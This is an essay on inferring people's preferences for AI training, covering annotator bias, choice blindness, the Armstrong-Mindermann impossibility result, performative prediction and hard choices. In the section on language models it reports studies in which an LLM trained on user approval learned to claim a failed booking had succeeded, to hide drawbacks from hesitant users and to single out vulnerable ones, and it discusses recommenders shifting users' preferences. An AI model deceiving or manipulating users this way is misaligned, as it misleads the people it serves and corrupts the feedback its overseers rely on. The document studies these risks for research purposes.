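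The Boltzmann rule gives each of two answers the same 50 per cent probability whether a person finds them equally good, prefers each half the time depending on what comes to mind, or clicks at random because the form requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when a person picks one answer in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. Training on the choice is much harder to defend if it followed the order of the answers on the screen.

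In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the inconsistent annotators also gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random error around the right answer. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could explain part of the difference. The study also doesn't show that the consistent annotators are right, or that removing the others would produce a better chatbot.

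A better statistical model, with separate terms for each annotator and each question, can work when the data contain enough variation, such as the same question in several wordings. But in most datasets the same person rarely judges the same answer twice, and Anna's receipts can't show what she would have chosen if the flats had appeared in a different order.

Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a car that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. In some pairs, one car earns more points during the clip while the other takes a better route towards the goal. Training people to judge by points or by route brought their answers much closer to the preference model the researchers had chosen, and rewording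 the question did so in some settings. The researchers kept the scoring rules fixed, so they could reasonably describe this as better measurement. But if people have no settled view about what makes an AI's answer good, the same kind of training could give them the preference that the reward model then learns.

### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

All of these problems might seem to call for more observation and a better account of people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't provide that account. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

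p(R) = π

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy π. Suppose Anna books a seaside holiday every summer. She may like the sea and plan sensibly. She may have no preferences at all and book the holiday out of habit, or she may want only to do exactly what she does. She may also hate the sea but plan so irrationally that she always books the holiday she will enjoy least.

That last possibility works for any behaviour at all. For every planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then give the opposite planner the opposite wants:

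−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, so the observer sees the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. An assistant could predict every booking Anna will ever make and still need a further assumption to conclude that she wants any of them.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. They showed that the absurd accounts are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think Anna loves the sea rather than hates it.

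They also argue that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This is a conjecture, since a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to reproduce Anna's behaviour, if the best program for predicting her simulates her wants and mistakes. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

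### What has to be added

Nobody would believe that Anna hates the sea. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say people can do this because they share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant can have such assumptions too, if its developers build them in or it learns them from people's judgements.

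A few obvious assumptions rule out the absurd cases, so the theorem is less of a practical obstacle than it first appears. But these assumptions don't settle the cases that reasonable people disagree about. Anna may go back to the coast because she loves it, or because she finds comparing holidays a chore and is a little too willing to avoid it. The assistant helps her by booking the coast again in the first case, and by making holidays easier to compare in the second.

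The assistant could ask Anna. If she says she would have liked the mountains but couldn't face the planning, that is useful evidence. But her statement is also behaviour, so the assistant still has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. The choice-blindness experiments are a reason not to trust such explanations completely.

An observer can detect some mistakes from people's behaviour by assuming something about what they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for this view. For example, if people prefer more money to less, someone who pays extra to bet on tails after a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row is probably wrong about the odds. It is harder to find an equally safe assumption about what people want from a holiday.

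Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that allows only random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to be late. The researchers simulated people with known biases moving around a grid, trained a neural network to imitate their planning, and worked backwards from their behaviour to infer what each one wanted.

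To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that people plan fairly well or that the observer already knows what they want in some of the tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network's imprecise planning reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

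A simpler fix is to adjust β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for adjusting it separately for each response, because lowering β for a whole type of question also gives less weight to responses from people who avoided the bias. This requires some way of recognising biased responses. Lowering β also only reduces the weight of a biased response, whereas a response biased in a known direction needs correcting.

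It is also difficult to learn the preferences of people who are still finding out what they like, the people Plott had in mind when he proposed that preferences emerge with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can learn which action this person prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the alternatives. An assistant that has seen only Anna's favourite therefore has little basis for choosing what to book when it is full. If the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule, the observer can recover the full ranking within some margin of error, because how often the person picks each option reflects how much they value it.

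*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower version of the impossibility result, for people who learn from experience which option tends to turn out well. Suppose 80 per cent of Anna's seaside holidays and 40 per cent of her mountain holidays are good, but she remembers a quarter of all good holidays as bad. She then remembers good holidays as often as someone with a perfect memory whose seaside holidays are good 60 per cent of the time and whose mountain holidays are good 30 per cent of the time. If both start with the same beliefs and decide in the same way, they will make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long anyone observes them.

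They also prove that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. Someone with a strong confirmation bias discounts bad experiences with an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, while the biased person will keep choosing it. The test can fail for someone with a fixed memory problem like the one in the example. Even where the test works, using it on Anna would mean ruining her seaside holidays to see whether she goes back, which nobody should want an assistant to do.

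### How many bad labels a reward model can absorb

Wu's study of choice blindness among annotators, mentioned earlier, also tested how bad labels affect a reward model. Wu recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

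Some people who stayed silent had noticed the swap. In 34.5 per cent of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 21 per cent it fitted the one on the screen. Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people who hadn't objected at the time described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that someone who notices a wrong label and says nothing produces the same training data as someone who doesn't notice.

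The experiment shows that annotators are poor at catching errors in the record of their choices, so asking them to check their own labels one at a time would probably not find many of the errors. It doesn't show that 91 per cent of real labels, or any other share, are wrong, because in ordinary annotation the system records the first click and nobody secretly reverses it.

Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models pick the better of two answers, calmly told them they had picked the other one, and asked them to explain. Nine accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. But the models could reread their original response, which included their reasons. When that response contained only a letter, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen, including DeepSeek-R1, where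 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In a further test, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median switching rate was 91 per cent. These models are older than today's best, which may do better. Switching under pressure is also a different failure from not noticing a swap, and a developer can avoid pressuring the judge by not arguing with it.

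Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required reversing 32.6 per cent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

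The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. If a fraction s of the labels is reversed at random, the data will show A winning with probability:

(1 − s) × 0.8 + s × 0.2

With 22 per cent of labels reversed, A wins 67 per cent of the time and the gap is 0.69, half of what it was. But A still scores higher than B, so the pair still counts as correct. With unlimited data, the order would stay correct until half of the labels were reversed, at which point the data would contain no information. The model has limited data, so noise puts some close pairs in the wrong order and accuracy falls slightly. Wu also found that models trained on worse labels relied more on superficial features, in particular giving higher scores to longer answers.

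A smaller gap does matter when the reward model has to choose among many candidates. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted reward model to select the answers it scored highest, and scored these with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 per cent. Yet every corrupted model's scores for its own selections rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

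Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The language models in the earlier test were more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference had been weak. If people's labelling errors are also concentrated in pairs with small gaps, reversing labels at random may understate the damage those errors do.

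Random reversals are also a poor stand-in for human error because they are independent, so a large dataset can average them out, whereas people who are swayed by wording or order tend to make the same mistakes. The study was also limited by its 50 participants from a single platform and by reward models much smaller than those in commercial use. The larger model tolerated twice as many bad labels, so a model of 70 billion parameters might tolerate more still. The percentages count only the errors that Wu added, although the original labels were already far from perfect.

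### When only corrections are recorded

An annotator chooses between two answers, but a user whose assistant acts first makes no such choice. The record contains what the assistant did and whether anyone objected. The developer has to decide how to interpret a lack of objection. The easiest option is to count it as approval, since otherwise most entries would show no preference.

Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions for a user, and 30 of them differ from what the user would have chosen. If the user notices and reports 13 per cent of those 30, the assistant receives about four complaints. If it counts every other action as a success, its measured accuracy is 96 per cent, when the true figure is 70 per cent.

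The 13 per cent figure comes from a laboratory task, the card trick with photographs, where people noticed that share of the swaps at once. Nobody knows the figure for assistants, and it must vary a great deal, since people will notice a payment to the wrong person far more often than a restaurant they would have ranked second. If this user caught 85 per cent of the wrong actions, as children did with familiar brands of chocolate, there would be about 26 complaints and a measured accuracy of 74 per cent, which is close to the true figure.

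The developer sees only the complaints, which depend on both the number of wrong actions and the share that users report:

complaints = wrong actions × share reported

Four complaints could mean four wrong actions that the user always reports, eight that they report half the time, or 40 that they report a tenth of the time. As with Anna's planner and her reward, the record determines only the combination of the number of wrong actions and the share reported. Complaints can also fall without the assistant improving. If the user comes to trust the assistant and starts to report only 7 per cent of wrong actions, complaints drop from about four to two and measured accuracy rises to 98 per cent.

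Wu's random label reversals shrink the gap between preferred and rejected options, so the model's predictions become less confident. Counting silence as approval has a different effect because it always favours whatever the assistant did. If a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry model to this record, treating each uncorrected action as a choice, 96 successes against 4 failures would give a gap of 3.18. The true figures of 70 and 30 would give 0.85. The model would therefore overestimate the strength of the user's preferences almost fourfold, and collecting more of the same data would reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting it.

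Asking for approval first, as dots do in OpenAI's examples, produces better evidence of what users prefer because they have to respond before anything happens. But approval shows only that the user prefers the proposal to doing nothing. If Anna approves a seaside flat, she has shown that she prefers it to no booking, but not that she prefers it to the mountains. For a television refund, the comparison with doing nothing is enough.

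The illustration also assumes that there is a fact about what the user would have chosen in each of the 30 cases. For constructed preferences, the number of wrong actions depends on how the options would have appeared, so there may be no exact number.

A developer can estimate the true error rate only by having the assistant sometimes let the user choose. If it did this on 100 randomly selected occasions and its prediction was wrong on 30 of them, the developer would estimate the error rate at 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. The user would have to make 100 decisions they had hoped to avoid, and some of their choices would depend on how the assistant presented the options.

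## Self-fulfilling predictions of preference

Counting silence as approval makes an assistant look more accurate than it is, but acting on a prediction can make the prediction itself more accurate by changing what the user goes on to prefer. Such a prediction is called self-fulfilling. Suppose Anna's assistant books the seaside flat, and in July she sincerely says that she prefers the sea to the mountains. The prediction has come true, but she might have said the opposite if the assistant had booked a mountain cabin.

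Forecasts can also be self-defeating. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

### A model that changes its own test data

Developers usually test a model on data that the model did not influence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) instead studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also mentions recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

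Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a single case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can reduce this risk by improving the predictions or by changing the people. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that *this* model produces:

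- Optimal: θ makes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over D(θ) as small as possible.
- Stable: with the data fixed at D(θ), no alternative θ′ makes the average of ℓ(Z; θ′) smaller than θ does.

Developers tend to find stable models by retraining. They repeatedly deploy a model, collect new data, and fit the best model to those data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and people's behaviour changes only slightly when the model does. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close but not necessarily identical.

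One of their examples, about a biased coin, can be adapted to holidays. Suppose an app displays the probability that a person will choose the sea. If it displays 50 per cent, 70 per cent of people choose the sea, and each additional percentage point displayed raises that share by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because displaying 75 makes 75 per cent of people choose the sea. But if the developer measures error by squaring the gap between the forecast and each person's choice (100 per cent for the sea, 0 for anything else), the forecast with the lowest average error is 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent of people then choose the sea. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes people's choices more uniform and therefore easier to predict.

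### Two assistants that both look right

Suppose 1,000 people would split evenly between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains if they chose for themselves, and nothing in their records indicates who would choose which. Suppose also that whichever holiday an assistant books for them, 70 per cent later say they prefer it to the other.

One company's assistant books seaside holidays for 1,000 people. Afterwards, 700 of them say they prefer the sea, and the company reports that its predictions are 70 per cent accurate. If a competitor had booked mountain holidays for the same people, 700 would have said they preferred the mountains, and the competitor would have reported the same accuracy. Yet before the bookings, neither assistant could have predicted people's choices better than a coin toss.

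At least 200 of the people who endorse the sea would have chosen the mountains. The company can't see this because its records include only people for whom the assistant acted. Retraining doesn't help, because a model fitted to these records will give each person a 70 per cent chance of preferring the sea. That figure will be right as long as the assistant keeps booking the sea, so both assistants are stable.

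Their forecasts are also calibrated, meaning that things given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is a standard test of an honest forecast, but Perdomo shows that it can guarantee little when forecasts influence outcomes. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates between 50 per cent and just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but can't tell one outcome from another, whereas one who always says 100 per cent would be right 99 per cent of the time. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise describes a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

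### When the less popular option scores higher

In the example with 1,000 people, the developer has no reason to favour either holiday. Now suppose that 60 per cent of people would choose the mountains if left alone. If an assistant books the mountains, 70 per cent later say they prefer them, and if it books the sea, 90 per cent say they prefer the sea.

| What the assistant does | Prefer the sea | Prefer the mountains | Accuracy of its best prediction |
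|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Books the mountains | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Books the sea | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The mountains are the best prediction of people's unassisted choices. But a developer would get the highest accuracy after the booking by having the assistant book the sea, which most people would not have chosen. Booking the mountains shifts the result by 10 percentage points, while booking the sea shifts it by 50.

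Retraining alone might never lead an assistant to book the sea, even though that is the optimal choice. An assistant that starts from people's ordinary choices will predict the mountains, book them, see 70 per cent agreement and keep booking them. Booking either holiday is stable, so the assistant will switch to the sea only if the developer or the training method tries both and compares the results.

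People may underestimate how much they will enjoy the sea, in which case a good travel agent would send them there. Or they may praise the flat because they can no longer cancel it. The accuracy figure would be 90 per cent either way, and it does not settle whether their earlier or later preference should count.

### Sharadin's argument

In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2023) builds an ethical argument on this possibility. He points out that a developer can correct an inaccurate prediction by changing the model or by changing the world. A climate model that predicts too much warming would become accurate if people burned enough coal. Training that scores only accuracy rewards both methods equally, so by default a model has no tendency toward one over the other.

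Sharadin argues that a model that only makes predictions still affects people who see those predictions or whose options depend on them. If a recommender predicts that someone will like a kind of music, it plays them more of it, and the mere exposure effect makes the prediction more accurate. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of a Netflix viewer who only moderately enjoys a recommended film and keeps pausing it. The system could revise its estimate of the viewer's taste, or it could keep recommending similar films until the viewer comes to like them.

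Sharadin is concerned with a proposal to use machine learning to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. He imagines a doctor whose software has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient actually prefers surgery, so the doctor shows the patient gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to protect the software's accuracy score. Doing so is plainly wrong, even though the two treatments are equally effective.

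Sharadin accepts that any useful prediction will have some effect on a patient, but he rules out shaping preferences *as a means* to accuracy. A hospital can keep doctors from doing this by not rewarding them for the software's score. Sharadin knows of no comparable way to establish that a trained model has no incentive to do it, and he argues that developers must find one before experiments with patients begin.

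The argument is convincing about what an accuracy score permits, but less informative about what training will produce. "Incentive" here means only that a behaviour would improve the score. If a developer trains a model once on choices that people made years ago, the model can't improve its score by influencing those people, because their choices are already in the data. The danger depends on how the developer collects data and selects models afterwards.

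### Incentives and accidental loops

Sharadin takes his definition of an incentive from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which distinguishes three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system behaves that way.

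This helps to distinguish a system that learns to change people from one that changes them by accident. The assistant that books the sea for 1,000 evenly divided people does so by accident. Its bookings change people's preferences, and its training data then seem to confirm the bookings, but it didn't choose the sea because of that effect. In the example with the 90 per cent figure, a training method that compares the two bookings will favour the sea *because* booking it changes more people.

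Training a model once on fixed records gives it no incentive to influence users, though using the model can still accidentally start a feedback loop. Retraining it on users' later responses completes the loop, but usually doesn't reward influence, provided that each round treats the latest data as given. By contrast, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. If the reward covers a long series of interactions, the system can collect more of it later by changing a user early on.

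Krueger and colleagues tested whether rewarding an agent only for immediate results keeps it from pursuing later ones. They used a game that the agent plays against its past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore refuse to cooperate, and with ordinary training it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although each still trained only on immediate reward, because the selection step favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes led to cooperation even without a selection step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time,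 because its current action was correlated with its previous one, which affected the reward it was about to receive.

A company that releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most approvals after three months is also running a selection step. If one version happens to make users more willing to approve its bookings, it will look more accurate and the company will keep it, even if nobody intended to influence users.

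### Evidence from recommender systems

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing readers an article makes them more interested in its topic, and that readers who dislike what they see gradually stop using the recommender. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so they showed only that the training method increased it. The increase appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the influence.

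*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a short-sighted one that considers only the next choice. The users were simulated, so the researchers could observe their preferences directly. The long-term recommender pushed users' preferences strongly towards one region, where they behaved more predictably. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree.

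The long-term recommender scored 7.49 and the short-sighted one 5.71 when judged by users' current preferences at each step. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. An ordinary engagement figure would not have shown this reversal, because it counts a satisfied user as a success even if the system has completely replaced the user's preferences. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by changing people, and they note that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice.

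### Evidence from language models

Language models can influence people in more ways than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

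In another setting, closer to the holiday with the 90 per cent figure, users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but they also ran simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users were easily swayed. There, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating most others properly.

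The best data from real users come from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. About 0.1 per cent of replies did. They trained a chatbot partly to raise that predicted score, and randomly assigned users to this chatbot or an otherwise identical one. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when the predicted score had a small weight in training, and by 28 per cent when it had a larger one. The replies became more positive and bubbly. Optimising too strongly for hearts could also produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to end a conversation.

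The experiment shows that a company can train a model to produce the reaction it predicts, but not that anyone's preferences changed. A count of hearts can't show whether people enjoyed the new replies more, acquired a taste for cheerfulness, or just responded to a warm goodbye.

More recent methods shorten the time between a user's response and the next update. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned continually from how a user responded to its outputs. After 50 interactions, it beat its starting version more than 85 per cent of the time when judged by the user's preferences. It also adapted when those preferences reversed. Such a model could be very useful for someone with settled tastes. But the researchers decided what the preferences were and when they changed, so the experiment could not show whether such a model would change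 a user's preferences.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed mathematically how a model and its users' preferences change in response to each other. In each round, users pick their favourites among the model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. If the model is trained only on those picks, an option with a large enough initial advantage displaces all the others.

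Even a slight preference can grow when an assistant is retrained on a user's choices. Suppose an assistant suggests pairs of holidays drawn evenly from the sea and the mountains, and a user offered one of each picks the sea 55 per cent of the time. The developer retrains the assistant only on her picks, and each round her preference moves halfway towards the new mix of suggestions. With these made-up numbers, Wei and colleagues' equations give a mix with 93 per cent of suggestions for the sea after ten rounds, and she picks it over the mountains 81 per cent of the time. The loop is accidental, since nothing in the training rewards the assistant for changing her preference. Its speed depends heavily on how quickly people's tastes drift, which is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement.

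So far, the evidence that training can teach a system to change people's preferences comes from simulations. Experiments with people show that predictions and defaults can shift preferences, and Meta's test shows that training can increase a chosen reaction. No study has yet shown that a personal assistant learned to change its users' preferences because this made its predictions come true.

### Shorter horizons and fixed data

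Rewarding an assistant only for immediate results removes some of its incentive to change a user, but Krueger and colleagues found that a selection step can bring that incentive back. Immediate rewards also fail to remove the incentive if the results already reflect the assistant's influence. If an assistant books Anna a seaside trip and asks her the next day whether she likes it, the booking may already have affected her answer. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to score the prediction against a choice Anna made before the assistant acted.

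Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change it made would benefit another learner instead. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most of their simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. It would also suit a personal assistant poorly, because the assistant's value depends on staying with one person.

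Slower retraining can make a system less erratic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes methods that prevent large changes from one model to the next. But these methods are designed to find a stable model, and the assistants with 70 per cent accuracy were already stable.

Accidental loops may be easier to correct with data from outside the loop. Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to a single outcome, wherever the model and the user began. In the holiday example, if half of the training data always came from a set split evenly between the sea and the mountains, the suggestions would end up evenly split, but the user would lose her slight preference for the sea. The remedy prevents one option from taking over by giving whoever chooses the reference data a lasting influence on her taste.

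### Penalties and comparison groups

Carroll and colleagues propose penalising a recommender for the changes it causes in users' preferences. They estimated how those preferences would develop under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then trained the system to make recommendations that suited users' initial preferences and these estimated ones, as well as their current preferences. This lowered the score under current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

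This worked even when the system had to learn from past behaviour how users change, but the estimates were too high for the worst recommender, an unpenalised system trained on simulated users. Its estimated combined score was 7.17, and its true score was 3.36. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as coming to enjoy a new kind of music, unless the developer lists them as safe. It is unclear what a random recommender would be in Anna's case, since an assistant that booked her a random holiday every summer would influence her at least as much as one that booked the sea.

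Filtering the training data seems less reliable. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove problematic conversations. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's results on safety tests.

A comparison group for whom the assistant does not act gives more direct evidence. Among the 1,000 evenly divided people, the assistant's predictions would be right 70 per cent of the time where it booked the holiday and 50 per cent where people chose for themselves. The 20-point difference estimates the effect of acting, with a margin of error of about 13 points if each group had 100 people. Measuring a 2-point effect with the same relative precision would take about 10,000 people in each group. Large companies could run a test of that size, since Meta's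 experiment covered at least a million prompts for each version. However, Meta's comparison group also used a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of having one.

The developer can also use the comparison group's unassisted choices for training. If it scores predictions only against those choices, the assistant earns no extra reward for predicting the sea when 60 per cent would choose the mountains. The assistant could still book the sea if the developer separately rewarded it for later approval, so the developer would have to stop using approval as a measure of accuracy in that reward too.

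Even with a perfect comparison group, the developer would not know which changes to prevent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's preferences, and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. If the assistant has booked Anna a seaside holiday five summers running and then lets her choose, her choice may already reflect those bookings. To detect that influence, the developer would need some users whose holidays the assistant had never booked.

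## Hard choices, life-changing choices and patients who cannot choose

A comparison group shows what people choose when no assistant acts for them, but even an unassisted choice may not reveal a preference the person already had. Someone choosing between two careers may find that neither is better, and someone deciding whether to have a child may have no way of knowing what being a parent would be like for them. In both cases, it is doubtful that the person has a preference for an assistant to predict. Most unconscious patients, by contrast, had values before they fell ill, but they can't apply them to the decision, so somebody else has to guess what they would choose.

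### Parity

Dana has offers to study medicine and philosophy, and after months of thought neither seems better to her. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that options like these may not be equally good either. If they were equally good, Dana could choose by tossing a coin.

Her small-improvement argument can be applied to Dana. Suppose the medical school adds a grant of $500. Medicine with the grant is better than medicine without it. If medicine and philosophy had been exactly as good as each other, the grant would tip the balance:

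medicine with $500 ≻ medicine ~ philosophy, so medicine with $500 ≻ philosophy

But Dana is as torn as before. She would rather have the grant than not, yet she doesn't think it makes medicine better than philosophy. So medicine and philosophy can't have been equally good, because then the grant would have settled the matter, as a five-cent discount would settle the choice between two identical tins of soup.

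Chang's chaining argument is meant to rule out the possibility that the options can't be compared at all. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, and a small improvement in one of them wouldn't change that. A dreadful painter, however, can be compared with Mozart, since he is clearly less creative. Suppose this painter improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang claims that no single small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. She calls the relation between them parity, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

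### Ignorance, vagueness and incomparability

Many philosophers explain hard choices without parity. The simplest such explanation is that Dana is missing information. If she knew how she would cope with night shifts, or whether she would ever find work as a philosopher, she would see that one option is better. The small-improvement argument would then fail, because the grant might make medicine the better option without her being able to tell. In a talk reprinted online in *Featured Philosopher*, Chang (2015) replies that a choice can remain hard even with full information about both options. This is difficult to check, since nobody choosing a career has full information.

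Others think "better than" is vague, like "bald". Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for some there is no definite answer. On a common version of this view, the claims that medicine is better, that philosophy is better, and that they are equal are each neither true nor false, although it is true that one of the three holds. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang says vagueness has always seemed to her the least plausible explanation, but she lists many philosophers who accept it.

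Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument depends on vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. In the same way, comparability could fade over many small improvements to the bad painter even though no single step removes it. This is a serious problem for the chaining argument. The small-improvement argument doesn't use a chain, so it needs a separate reply.

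If the chaining argument fails, medicine and philosophy might be incomparable. Chang (2012) objects in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* that a choice is justified only by how the options compare, so nothing could justify choosing between incomparable ones. A defender of incomparability could answer that Dana needs only a good reason for whichever option she takes, and she has good reasons for both.

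An assistant's forecast would mean something different under each explanation. If Dana is only missing information, a system with data on thousands of similar students might predict better than she can which course would suit her, and telling her would help. If "better" is vague in her case, a score of 0.62 for medicine is more precise than the thing it measures. If the options are incomparable or on a par, her reasons so far don't favour either one. The system could still forecast which she will choose, but it wouldn't be forecasting a preference she already has.

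### Committing and drifting

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang distinguishes two ways a person can choose when their existing reasons don't settle the matter. Dana can commit to medicine by putting herself behind something about it, such as taking responsibility for people who are ill. Chang thinks this gives her a new reason to choose medicine, which she calls a will-based reason, and that it can make medicine the better option *for her*. Or Dana can drift into medicine, which means choosing it on purpose without putting herself behind anything about it. Committing can create reasons only where the existing ones leave the choice open, so Dana couldn't use it to make a plainly bad career worth having.

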